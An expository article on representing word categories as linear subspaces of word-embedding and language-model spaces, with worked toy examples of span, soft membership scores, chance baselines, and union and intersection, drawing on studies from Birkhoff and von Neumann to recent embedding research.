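# Representing word categories as linear subspaces of an embedding space, with set operations

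## Word vectors and linear subspaces

A word embedding is a table or model that assigns each word, or each word in context, a vector, which is a list of typically fifty to a few thousand real numbers. Words with similar uses receive similar vectors, so a program can compare meanings by doing arithmetic on the vectors. The word "colour" has a vector, but the class of colour words (red, blue, green and so on) and combinations such as "colour words that also name fruits" do not.

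One way to fill that gap is to represent a category as a linear subspace, a flat set of vectors that passes through the origin and contains the vectors of the category's members. Union, intersection and "not" then become standard operations of linear algebra that require no retraining of the embedding. The mathematics dates from the nineteenth century, and its logical interpretation from a 1936 paper on quantum mechanics. This approach also bears on the open question of how far large language models encode concepts as directions or subspaces of their internal spaces.

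### How words get their vectors

Classical language-processing systems represented a word only as a string of letters or an index in a vocabulary list, according to the textbook chapter *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*. This representation makes "cat" no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". An embedding instead represents each word by coordinates learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text.

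The two best-known procedures are word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). Word2vec trains a small neural network to predict which words occur near which, and keeps the network's weights as the vectors. GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the text. It then adjusts two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of others, until the dot product of word i's first vector with word j's second approximates the logarithm of the probability that the two occur together. *Mittens* (2018), which extends GloVe, explains that a weighting function reduces the noise from rare pairs. Two words with similar neighbours must produce similar dot products with the same neighbour vectors, which pulls their own vectors together.

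Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on 11.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire text, with a context window of ten words. The new vectors cover 1,291,146 words and come in versions with 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions (a dimension is one position in the list). On a standard test of analogies ("man is to king as woman is to what?"), they found the right word 46% of the time with 50 dimensions and 72% with 300. Language models have long outperformed such tables on most tasks, but Carlson and colleagues argue that the tables remain useful where data or computing power is limited, and for interpretability research.

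These embeddings are *static*: each spelling has one vector, so "orange" the fruit and "orange" the colour share it. In *contextual* embeddings, the vector also depends on the surrounding words. BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, computes a vector of this kind for each token (a word or a piece of one), so "orange" gets different vectors in "orange juice" and "orange paint". Large language models compute contextual vectors, called hidden states, at each layer. A language model therefore has many embedding spaces, and a finding about one may not hold in another. One of the main criticisms of the literature in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) is that theorems about the final layer are often used to support claims about the middle ones.

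A contextual model still has a static table of word vectors at its output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses λ(x) for the vector the model computes from the text so far, x, and γ(y) for the fixed "unembedding" vector of each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). A researcher can build a category from hidden states such as λ(x) or from unembedding vectors, and the two results may differ.

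### Length, angle, span and projection

A vector with n coordinates is a point in n-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin (the point where every coordinate is zero) to that point. Vectors add coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying a vector by a number scales its length, and a negative number also reverses its direction.

The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

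u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The *length* of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of u · u. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the *cosine* of the angle between the vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (*orthogonal*) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The dot product of u and w = (−4, 3) is 0, so they are orthogonal. Cosine is the usual measure of similarity between word vectors.

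The *span* of some vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, where the weights can be positive, negative or zero. A single nonzero vector spans a line through the origin, and two vectors, neither of which is a multiple of the other, span a plane. Every span is a *linear subspace*, which means that adding two of its members or scaling one gives another member. So a subspace that contains v also contains −v, 100v and the origin. The *rank* of a collection of vectors is the dimension of its span, or the number of independent directions in it. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) have rank 1 because the second is twice the first.

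Many lists of vectors span the same subspace, and the most convenient is an *orthonormal basis*. Its vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, and the number of them equals the rank. Suppose the starting vectors are p = (3, 4, 0) and q = (3, 4, 2). Dividing p by its length gives e₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The part of q along e₁ is (q · e₁)e₁ = 5e₁ = (3, 4, 0). Subtracting it from q leaves (0, 0, 2), and dividing that by its length gives e₂ = (0, 0, 1). Together, e₁ and e₂ span the same plane as p and q.

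With such a basis, *projection* is easy to compute. The projection of v onto a subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to v, and it equals

P(v) = (v · e₁)e₁ + (v · e₂)e₂ + …

with one term for each basis vector. For v = (5, 0, 4) and the plane above, the two dot products are 3 and 4, so P(v) = 3e₁ + 4e₂ = (1.8, 2.4, 4). The remainder, v − P(v) = (3.2, −2.4, 0), is orthogonal to the plane. The projection has length 5 and the remainder length 4, and by Pythagoras 25 + 16 = 41, the squared length of v. Projection thus splits any vector into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it.

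An *affine subspace* is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed offset. For example, the points (t, 1), for every number t, form a horizontal line that does not pass through the origin. Doubling (3, 1) gives (6, 2), which is not on the line, so the line is an affine subspace but not a linear one.

The difference between linear and affine subspaces matters for language models. Adding the same vector c to every unembedding vector γ(y) multiplies each term exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) by the same factor exp(λ(x) · c), which cancels when the model turns the terms into probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore call the unembedding space only an affine space, because the model's predictions don't determine where the origin is, and a linear subspace has to pass through the origin. They also find that the predictions don't determine angles. An invertible linear map can stretch the unembedding space without changing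 any prediction, as long as a matching map on the context vectors compensates. Such a map carries spans to spans, but it generally doesn't preserve right angles. Anything that relies on orthogonality, including projection, therefore depends on a choice of dot product that the model's outputs don't determine.

### Why one vector is too little for a category

Many statements about words concern sets of words. *Subspace Representations for Soft Set Operations and Sentence Similarities* (Ishibashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "apple" and "orange", which have separate meanings and together point to the concept of fruit. A sentence is also roughly a set of words. The paper compares "A boy walks in this park" with "The kid runs in the square", which mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "in". Counting shared words therefore badly understates the similarity, and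 a better comparison needs both the set structure and the geometry of the word vectors.

The simplest summary of a set is its average vector, which gives the centre of the members but not how they spread. Suppose one category has the members (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and another has (2, 2, 3) and (2, 2, −3). Both average to (2, 2, 0), although the first pair differs only in the first two coordinates and the second pair only in the third. Judging membership by cosine with the average can also make full members look doubtful. For example, (4, 0, 0) has a cosine of only 0.71 with the average of its own category. The two pairs span different planes, which meet in the line through the origin and (2, 2, 0), and each plane contains both members of its category.

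Two averages also have no obvious intersection, and neither do two directions that each represent a concept. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, observes that researchers have mostly studied whether concept directions exist, and have said little about how one concept includes another or how two concepts combine.

### From quantum propositions to sets of words

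Hermann Grassmann had described the basic operations on subspaces by the 1860s (Widdows, Kitto and Cohen, 2021, *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*). Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936), in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, interpreted these operations as logic. In classical mechanics, the state of a physical system is a point in an abstract space, and a statement about the system, such as that its momentum lies in a certain range, corresponds to a subset of the points. "And", "or" and "not" are then the intersection, union and complement of subsets. In quantum mechanics, experimentally testable statements correspond to linear subspaces instead. Birkhoff and von Neumann concluded, from arguments they called heuristic, that the logic of such statements should be "formally indistinguishable from the calculus of linear subspaces". Intersection stands for "and", the sum of two subspaces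 for "or", and the orthogonal complement for "not". The resulting algebra, now known as quantum logic, resembles ordinary logic but lacks the distributive law.

The vectors in this algebra need not describe particles. Search engines had represented documents and queries as vectors since the 1960s, in spaces that already satisfied the mathematical conditions. Widdows (2003) applied the algebra to word meaning in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*. For a query such as "web NOT internet", from a user interested in spiders, Widdows applied the "not" of quantum logic to the query vector itself. Widdows and colleagues later asked whether "vector logic" would be a better name than "quantum logic", since the connection with physics is partly a historical accident.

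Ishibashi and colleagues then set out the whole correspondence for pretrained word embeddings in a 2022 preprint, published at NAACL in 2024, and tested it on finding words and comparing sentences. They took the first five rows below from quantum logic. They added the last row themselves, along with a measure of similarity between sets, because quantum logic had no graded membership suited to word vectors.

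| Sets of words | Subspaces of the embedding |
|---|---|
| a word | its vector |
| a set of words | the span of the words' vectors |
| complement | orthogonal complement: all vectors at right angles to the whole subspace |
| union | sum space: all vectors a + b, with a from one subspace and b from the other |
| intersection | all vectors that lie in both subspaces |
| membership, yes or no | soft membership score, from 0 to 1: the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the subspace |

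### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode human concepts as directions or linear subspaces. The strong version covers every feature that a network uses, while the weak version covers only some of them. Lee and colleagues credit this distinction to Smith (2024).

On one common reading of "subspace", which Park and colleagues trace to the early work on word vectors, the differences "woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king" and so on all lie along one line, and that line represents the concept male/female. A category subspace, by contrast, contains the vectors of the words themselves. A model's gender differences could lie along one line while the span of its male words was of no particular interest, or the reverse. Differences also need pairs, and a category such as "animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical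 and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

### A toy space for worked examples

Five words in four dimensions are enough to try every operation in the table. The coordinates are invented, not learned from a corpus, and are small so that a reader can check each calculation by hand.

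| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| apple | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| orange | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| sunset | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| chair | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Two category subspaces go with them:

Colour = span(red, orange)

Fruit = span(apple, orange)

"Orange" appears in both lists of members because the English word names a colour and a fruit. "Sunset" and "chair" appear in neither.

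## Representing a category as a span and scoring membership

To build a category subspace, Ishibashi and colleagues look up the vector of each word in a list of members and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix, so k words in a d-dimensional embedding give a k × d matrix. They then orthonormalize the rows. The subtraction method shown earlier for p and q is enough for this step. A row that is a weighted sum of earlier rows becomes zero after the subtraction and drops out. The program needs to keep only the resulting basis.

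In the toy space, the vector for "red" has length 1, so e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0). The part of "orange" along e₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting it from "orange" leaves (0, 1, 1, 0), and dividing by its length, √2, gives e₂ = (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0). Colour therefore consists of all vectors of the form (a, b, b, 0).

Listing a word twice, or making its vector ten times as long, doesn't change the subspace. Each linearly independent word vector adds one dimension, whether the word is central to the category or marginal.

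### From a yes-or-no test to a score

Testing whether a word's vector lies in the subspace works for the words on the list but fails for almost every other word. A 5-dimensional subspace of a 300-dimensional space is the set of solutions to 295 independent equations, and an unseen word's vector would have to satisfy all of them exactly. In an example from Ishibashi and colleagues, the vector for "boy" may lie very close to a subspace built from other masculine nouns, but the test still returns 0, as it would for "chair".

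Their replacement measures an angle. For a word vector v and a subspace S, it takes the largest absolute cosine between v and any vector in S:

score(v, S) = max |a · v| / (‖a‖ ‖v‖), over all nonzero a in S

There is no need to search through every a. Split v into its projection P(v) and a remainder at right angles to S. The remainder contributes nothing to a · v, so a · v = a · P(v). The absolute value of a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so |a · v| is at most ‖a‖ ‖P(v)‖, and it reaches that limit when a points along P(v). The maximum is therefore

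score(v, S) = ‖P(v)‖ / ‖v‖ = √((v · e₁)² + (v · e₂)² + …) / ‖v‖

The soft membership score is the length of the word vector's projection onto the category's subspace S, divided by the length of the word vector. This equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the word vector and S, so the score is 1 for a vector inside S and 0 for a vector perpendicular to S.

Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, had already used the same quantity to find new members for categories such as animals and composers. Some researchers use its square, which is the share of the word vector's squared length that lies in the subspace.

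For "apple" and Colour, the dot products with e₁ and e₂ are 0 and 0.71. The projection is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), with length 0.71, and "apple" itself has length 1, so the score is 0.71. The five toy words score as follows:

| Word | Score in Colour |
|---|---|
| red | 1 |
| orange | 1 |
| apple | 0.71 |
| sunset | 0.71 |
| chair | 0 |

The score of "apple" in Colour comes entirely from "orange". A span contains the differences between its members as well as the members themselves, so Colour contains orange − red = (0, 1, 1, 0). This vector has no red component but scores 1 in Colour, and "apple" and "sunset" each lie at 45 degrees to it.

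### What a random vector scores

A score of 0.71 sounds high, but it is what a random vector would typically get in this example. To see why, rotate the coordinate axes so that the first k of them span the subspace. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each squared coordinate has an expected value of 1/d. The squared score is the sum of the first k squared coordinates, so

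expected squared score = k/d

and the typical score is about √(k/d). For a plane in four dimensions this is √(2/4) = 0.71. In a 300-dimensional embedding the typical scores are:

| Dimension k of the subspace | Typical score of a random vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.41 |
| 150 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 1 |

The spread around these values is small. For k = 50, about two thirds of random vectors score between 0.37 and 0.44. A score of 0.41 is therefore far above chance in a subspace built from five words, but it is about what a random vector scores in one built from fifty. Scores from subspaces of different dimensions are comparable only after correcting for dimension.

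Adding a word to the list can never lower another word's score, because the subspace never shrinks. Suppose someone adds "sunset" to Colour as the name of a paint shade. Then orange − red − sunset = (0, 1, 0, 0), which is the vector for "apple", so "apple" now scores 1. In a 300-dimensional embedding, 300 linearly independent Colour words span the whole space, so every word, including "chair", scores 1 in Colour.

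Real categories are large enough for this to happen. In *Investigating Word-Class Distributions in Word Vector Spaces*, Sasano and Korhonen (2020) took lists of 330 bird words and 409 clothing words from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges word senses from general to specific. Their vectors have 300 dimensions, so the full span of either list would almost certainly contain the entire vocabulary.

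### How many words and how many components

A subspace built from too few words depends heavily on which words the researcher chose. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured this in the text encoder of an image generator, for categories of harmful content such as violence and harassment. They drew two non-overlapping samples of 5, 10 or 20 phrases from the same category, built a subspace from each, and compared the two by their canonical angles, the successive smallest angles between two subspaces. The angles were large for small samples and shrank as the samples grew. Harmless categories behaved the same way, so the instability is a general property of the method.

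Using more words makes the estimate more stable but brings the subspace closer to filling the embedding space. The usual solution is to take many words and keep only the leading components. The first component, u₁, is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of its squared dot products with the members' vectors. The second, u₂, does the same among unit vectors orthogonal to u₁, and so on. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, finds all the components at once, and the first k form a basis of the *truncated* subspace.

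Truncation also removes directions along which the members barely extend. For example, the members (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0) span a plane that contains (0, 1, 0), so that vector scores 1, even though neither member has a second coordinate above 0.01. If only the first component is kept, which is roughly (1, 0.005, 0), the same vector scores only 0.005. However, the members themselves no longer score exactly 1. Vector length also affects the result, because longer vectors contribute more to the sum of squares. Many researchers scale all word vectors to length 1 beforehand.

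To test how many components are enough, Lee randomly split each category of more than 50 words into a training part and a test part, built truncated subspaces from the training part, and averaged the scores of the held-out words over 50 splits. One component gave average scores between 0.42 and 0.67, depending on the category. Each additional component, up to 25, added relatively little.

Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2017), in *Representing Sentences as Low-Rank Subspaces*, found a similar pattern for the words of a sentence. Over 53,396 sentences, three components held about 70% of the total squared length of the word vectors, four held 80% and five held 90%. But the sentences averaged only about ten words, and four components would hold 40% even if the ten vectors had equal lengths and were all at right angles to one another. The vectors are therefore concentrated in a few directions, but less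 strongly than the comparison of four dimensions with the full 300 suggests.

Lee then used ten components to find new members, accepting a word if it scored above 0.6 and had a positive dot product with u₁. The highest-scoring new composers were Schumann and Beethoven (both 0.84) and Stravinsky (0.80). The mistakes included "london" as a tourist attraction (0.76) and "aren", apparently a fragment of "aren't", as a basketball player (0.72). The top months all scored about 0.98, while the top animal, "horses", scored 0.81. Unlike animal names, month names have nearly interchangeable uses, so a single threshold is stricter for some categories than for others.

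### The mean and the directions common to all words

The chance level of √(k/d) assumes vectors that point in random directions, and word vectors don't. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the mean of all the word vectors is far from zero in every embedding they tested, with a length between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. In a widely used GloVe table, the mean vector has length 3.15, while the average length of a word vector is 8.30.

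The average component of a GloVe vector along the mean direction is 3.15, so a typical word scores about 3.15/8.30 = 0.38 against the single line through the mean, while a random vector would score 0.06. Category members share this component, so a category subspace nearly contains the line, and even unrelated words get a substantial membership score. Scoring a random sample of the vocabulary, or scoring words against subspaces built from random word lists, gives a safer baseline than the formula.

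The same effect complicates Lee's conclusion that u₁ is the "defining" vector, with the most general information about the category. Held-out members always had a positive dot product with u₁, while their dot products with the later components scattered around zero. But Lee's procedure does not subtract a mean. In an embedding with a large mean vector, the first component of almost any word list would point roughly along that vector and have positive dot products with most of the vocabulary. Some of the 0.42 to 0.67 that u₁ captures may therefore come from the mean vector rather than from anything specific to composers or animals.

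Mu and Viswanath found that even after subtracting the mean, roughly ten of the 300 dimensions still dominate, and the first two largely reflect word frequency. They recommend subtracting the mean from every word vector and then projecting away the top d/100 or so directions, which is two or three for d = 300. In a test of sorting words into categories, this raised the share of correctly grouped words for word2vec from 75% to 84% on one dataset and from 72% to 82% on another. It made no difference for GloVe on either dataset. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) uses a soft projection matrix to shrink the dominant directions instead of deleting them.

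The problem is worse for hidden states inside language models. These lie in a narrow cone, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) warns that a high cosine between two of them may therefore reflect directions that all words share. A few "rogue" dimensions also have such large means and variances that they would dominate any subspace built from the raw states. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) therefore divides each dimension by its standard deviation before computing any subspaces.

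By default, standard principal component analysis of a category's members subtracts the category's own mean rather than the mean of the whole vocabulary. The resulting directions describe how members differ from one another, not what they have in common. For example, the members (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) have mean (2, 2, 0). Subtracting it gives (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0), which span a single line, and the mean itself scores 0 against that line. A researcher who centres on the category must therefore keep the mean as an offset, which makes the category an affine subspace. Keeping the offset has a measured advantage in language models.

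### Words with several senses

The words that researchers use to study categories are often ambiguous. Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, looked up the words from two psychological datasets in WordNet. Category names averaged between four and five senses, and category members between three and five.

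An ambiguous member brings its other senses into the subspace, so including "orange" in Colour gives "apple" a score there. Ambiguity can also keep a word out of a category it belongs to. According to *Probing for Semantic Classes* (2019), a static vector represents a word's frequent senses well and its rare ones poorly. As a result, words that belong to a class only through an uncommon sense, such as "stock" meaning livestock, tended to rank near the bottom in Sasano and Korhonen's results.

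One remedy with static embeddings is to leave ambiguous words off the list. Truncation also helps when the other members are unambiguous, because a direction present in only one word's vector adds little to the sum of squares. With contextual embeddings, a researcher can instead collect the vectors of "orange" from many sentences, cluster them, and use only the cluster for the colour.

### Queen, uncle and the category "male"

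The next example has no ambiguous words and no common vector to blame. Give each word four coordinates, for human, gender (positive for male), royal and family:

| Word | Human | Gender | Royal | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| king | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| queen | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| uncle | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The category "male" can be built from the vectors for "man" and "king". The vector for "man" has length √1.25 ≈ 1.12, and dividing it by its length gives the first basis vector, e₁ = (0.89, 0.45, 0, 0). The difference king − man is (0, 0, 1, 0), which lies entirely along the royalty dimension. It has length 1 and is at right angles to e₁, so it serves as the second basis vector, e₂.

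"Queen" has dot products of 0.67 with e₁ and 1 with e₂. Its projection has length √(0.45 + 1) = 1.20 and its vector has length 1.5, so it scores 0.80. "Uncle" has dot products of 1.12 and 0, so its projection has length 1.12. Its vector also has length 1.5, so it scores 0.75. "Queen" therefore scores as more male than "uncle", even though the subspace was built from two male words.

Two properties of the method together cause this. First, the span includes every direction in which its members differ, so royalty counts fully toward a word's score for being male. Second, the score squares each dot product, so v and −v always score the same. Even if the subspace were the gender axis alone, "king" and "queen" would both score 0.33, because their gender coordinates, 0.5 and −0.5, have the same square.

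Keeping only the first component doesn't correct the ranking, since "queen" then scores 0.71 and "uncle" 0.66. Lee's requirement of a positive dot product with u₁ doesn't correct it either, because "queen" shares the human and royal coordinates and so meets the requirement easily.

Adding another example, "uncle", helps here because it contributes the family axis, uncle − man = (0, 0, 0, 1). The subspace then consists of all vectors whose gender coordinate is half their human coordinate. Every male word with these coordinates now scores 1, and "queen" stays at 0.80, which is below the chance level of 0.87 for three dimensions out of four. The ranking is right, but only because the subspace includes a dimension for every way in which male words vary. In a real embedding, words vary in hundreds of ways, and the subspace fills the whole embedding space before the list covers them all.

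A single signed direction solves the problem. Let "woman" be (1, −0.5, 0, 0). Then man − woman = (0, 1, 0, 0), and the ordinary signed cosine with this vector is 0.33 for "uncle" and −0.33 for "queen". The subtraction cancels the human coordinate, and the resulting vector has no royalty component. Unlike the span, this method requires a word known not to be male.

### Nearest neighbours, centroids and trained classifiers

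The subspace score competes with simpler ones. A program can take the highest cosine between the new word and any single member (the nearest neighbour), or the cosine with the average of the members (the centroid). For the "male" example, with "man" and "king" as the members, the four scores are:

| Score | queen | uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.78 | 0.75 |
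| Centroid | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Signed direction, man − woman | −0.33 | 0.33 |

All the members and their centroid lie in the span, so the subspace score is never lower than the other two scores in the first three rows. The methods should therefore be compared by whether they rank members above non-members, not by how high their scores are.

Ishibashi and colleagues argue for the subspace with the example of "royalty" and the sentence "We are the king and queen". A nearest-neighbour score matches "royalty" to "king" alone, whereas a projection can draw on both words. Suppose a category has the members (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Their midpoint, (2, 2, 0), scores 1 in their span but only 0.71 by nearest neighbour, and it seems right to count it as a member. But (2, −2, 0), half the difference between the members, also scores 1 in the span, although its cosine with the centroid is 0. Whether the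 subspace is the better model depends on whether differences between members belong to the category. The extra freedom helps with "royalty", but it also admits "queen" to the category "male".

Sasano and Korhonen compared eight ways of modelling a word class, but did not test the subspace score. They used two kinds of English word classes: nouns that can be the object of a given verb, such as "role" and "golf" for "play", and WordNet classes such as placental mammals. They gave each method 200 members of a class, then used it to rank one further member among 999 non-members. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Random ordering would score less than 0.01. The figures below are averages over three 300-dimensional embeddings.

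| Method | Uses non-members? | Verb objects | WordNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | no | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Average of the k nearest members | no | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian distribution | no | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | no | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| One-class support vector machine | no | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Offset from non-members to members | yes | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Linear support vector machine | yes | 0.34 | 0.23 |
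| Curved support vector machine | yes | 0.38 | 0.24 |

A support vector machine is a classifier that learns a boundary between two sets of examples. The linear version learns a flat boundary, so its score amounts to a signed direction plus a constant. The offset method uses a simpler signed direction, from the centroid of the non-members to the centroid of the members, after scaling both to length 1. The Gaussian method is the most similar in the table to a truncated subspace, because it can allow members to spread further in some directions than in others.

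Allowing for the spread helped with verb objects but not at all with WordNet classes, which are closer to what people mean by a category. Including non-members as examples made a larger difference. On both kinds of classes, the two trained classifiers, which used 2,000 non-members, beat every method that used only members. Sasano and Korhonen conclude that the members occupy a definite region of the space, but that the members alone are not enough to find it. This conclusion is directly relevant to category subspaces, which are built from members alone. With 200 words in 300 dimensions, the full span would also have a chance level of 0.82, so a subspace would need heavy truncation before it could be competitive with these methods.

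The classifiers' advantage shrinks when they have fewer examples. In a Japanese version of the verb test, the curved classifier's score fell from 0.44 with 200 members to 0.26 with 25, while the centroid's fell only from 0.17 to 0.16. The offset method was inconsistent across embeddings, scoring 0.28 on English verb objects with one embedding and 0.12 with GloVe. For a user with five words and no list of non-members, a subspace or a centroid is still a reasonable choice.

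### Does a high score mean a typical member?

People treat category membership as a matter of degree. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, 209 students rated how well items fitted their idea of a category, on a scale from 1 (very good example) to 7. Chairs and sofas averaged 1.04 as examples of furniture, and stoves averaged 5.4. In *HyperLex*, Vulić and Gerz (2016) collected ratings for 2,616 pairs of concepts from hundreds of English speakers and confirmed that category membership is more gradual than binary. They also found a wide gap between these ratings and the predictions of the models of the time. A geometric membership score between 0 and 1 is also graded, but it may have little to do with how people judge membership.

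The full span cannot rank its own members by typicality, because "robin" and "penguin" both score exactly 1 if both are on the list. The scores could only rank words that the researcher left off the list, or members after the span is truncated.

Sasano and Korhonen tested their eight methods on eight of Rosch's categories using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The centroid reached 0.20, the k nearest members 0.29, the linear classifier 0.33 and the curved classifier 0.28. The offset was best at ordering the words within a category, with 0.35, although it was not the best at finding the category's boundary. With GloVe vectors, where it had been so poor at finding members, it reached 0.44.

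Larger and newer models don't necessarily do better. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories. For every model, clustering the items by their vectors produced groups that matched the human categories well above chance. But in the input-layer vectors of most large text generators, the cosine between an item and the name of its category had a correlation with typicality below 0.15, compared with about 0.25 to 0.40 for word2vec, GloVe and most BERT-type models. The layers that separated categories best tended to preserve typicality worse than the input layer did.

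Some of these low figures are due to how researchers extract the vectors. Renner and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.43 on one set of British ratings by averaging BERT's vectors for each word over many sentences. Sorting the vectors into clusters for different senses raised this to 0.47, and combining the result with a WordNet measure gave 0.55. Agreement between human raters sets a rough ceiling, and the British ratings correlate with Rosch's American ones at only 0.57 to 0.66 on the items they share. As a baseline, word frequency alone correlates at 0.32 with the British ratings, though at only 0.06 with Rosch's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concept vectors derived from a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, match category structure more clearly than static word vectors do.

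The vector for a category's name may also represent the category poorly. In *Instantiation* (2018), the vectors of individual people such as Marie Curie and Einstein had an average cosine of 0.16 with the noun for their category, compared with 0.55 with the centroid of its members. Part of that difference arises because each member contributes to the centroid. Still, it is a reason to represent a category using its members, as centroids and subspaces do, rather than its name.

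The centroid can track typicality fairly well when the vectors suit the task. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) derives its vectors from people's behaviour instead of from text. Their dot product with the category's centroid had a median correlation of 0.55 with typicality ratings, compared with the 0.20 that Sasano and Korhonen found for centroids of text-based vectors. The two studies used different categories and ratings, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the information in text-based vectors and not from the scoring formula.

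## Union as a sum of subspaces and intersection as their overlap

The category "colour or fruit" should contain everything in Colour and everything in Fruit. Pooling the two subspaces' vectors does this, but the pool is not a subspace. "Red" lies in Colour and "apple" lies in Fruit, but their sum, (1, 1, 0, 0), lies in neither, because every vector in Colour has equal second and third coordinates and every vector in Fruit has equal first and third coordinates. Pooling two subspaces gives a subspace only when one already contains the other. Otherwise, the pool has no basis and no projection, so a program cannot use it in further subspace operations.

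Quantum logic therefore replaces the union with the sum space A + B, which is the smallest subspace that contains both.

### Computing the sum space

Ishibashi and colleagues compute the sum space by stacking the basis vectors of both subspaces in one matrix and orthonormalizing the rows. The toy example has four rows:

- from Colour: (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0)
- from Fruit: (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0)

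The two Colour rows are already orthonormal. Removing the part of (0, 1, 0, 0) that lies along the second row leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), and dividing this by its length gives (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0). The last row is a weighted sum of the other three, so it becomes zero and drops out. Three basis vectors remain, and "colour or fruit" consists of all vectors of the form (a, b, c, 0).

The number of dimensions follows a rule similar to the one for counting the members of two overlapping sets:

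dim(A + B) = dim A + dim B − dim(A ∩ B)

Adding dim A and dim B counts the shared dimensions twice, so dim(A + B) = dim A + dim B − dim(A ∩ B). Colour and Fruit are each two-dimensional and share only the line through "orange", so their sum has dimension 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

Rounding errors usually leave a redundant row tiny instead of exactly zero. Intel's guide to computing angles between subspaces uses a threshold to decide how many rows count as independent. The released code for word subspaces has no such check when it builds a sum space. As long as there are no more rows than dimensions, it returns one basis vector per row. For Colour and Fruit, it returns four, which span the whole toy space, including "chair". When two lists share a word, removing the duplicate before running the code avoids the extra basis vector.

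### Why the union takes in too much

The table gives each toy word's score in both categories, in their sum and in their intersection. The last row gives the typical score of a random vector.

| Word | Colour | Fruit | Colour + Fruit | Colour ∩ Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.58 |
| apple | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| orange | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sunset | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.58 |
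| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| random vector | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

"Sunset" is in neither list and scores no better than chance in either category, but it is a full member of their union, because orange − red − apple = (0, 0, 1, 0).

A word's score in the sum space is at least the larger of its scores in the two subspaces, because the sum contains both and enlarging a subspace never lowers a score. For the same reason, its score in the intersection is at most the smaller of the two. *Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices* (2026) gives the general rule that enlarging one of two subspaces never increases any of the angles between them.

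A vector can score far higher against the sum of two subspaces than against either one. For example, the lines through the origin and the points (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.17) are ten degrees apart. The vector (0, 1) scores 0 against the first line and 0.17 against the second, but 1 against their sum, which is the whole plane. When two categories are similar, their union still gives full weight to the direction in which they differ, however small the difference is.

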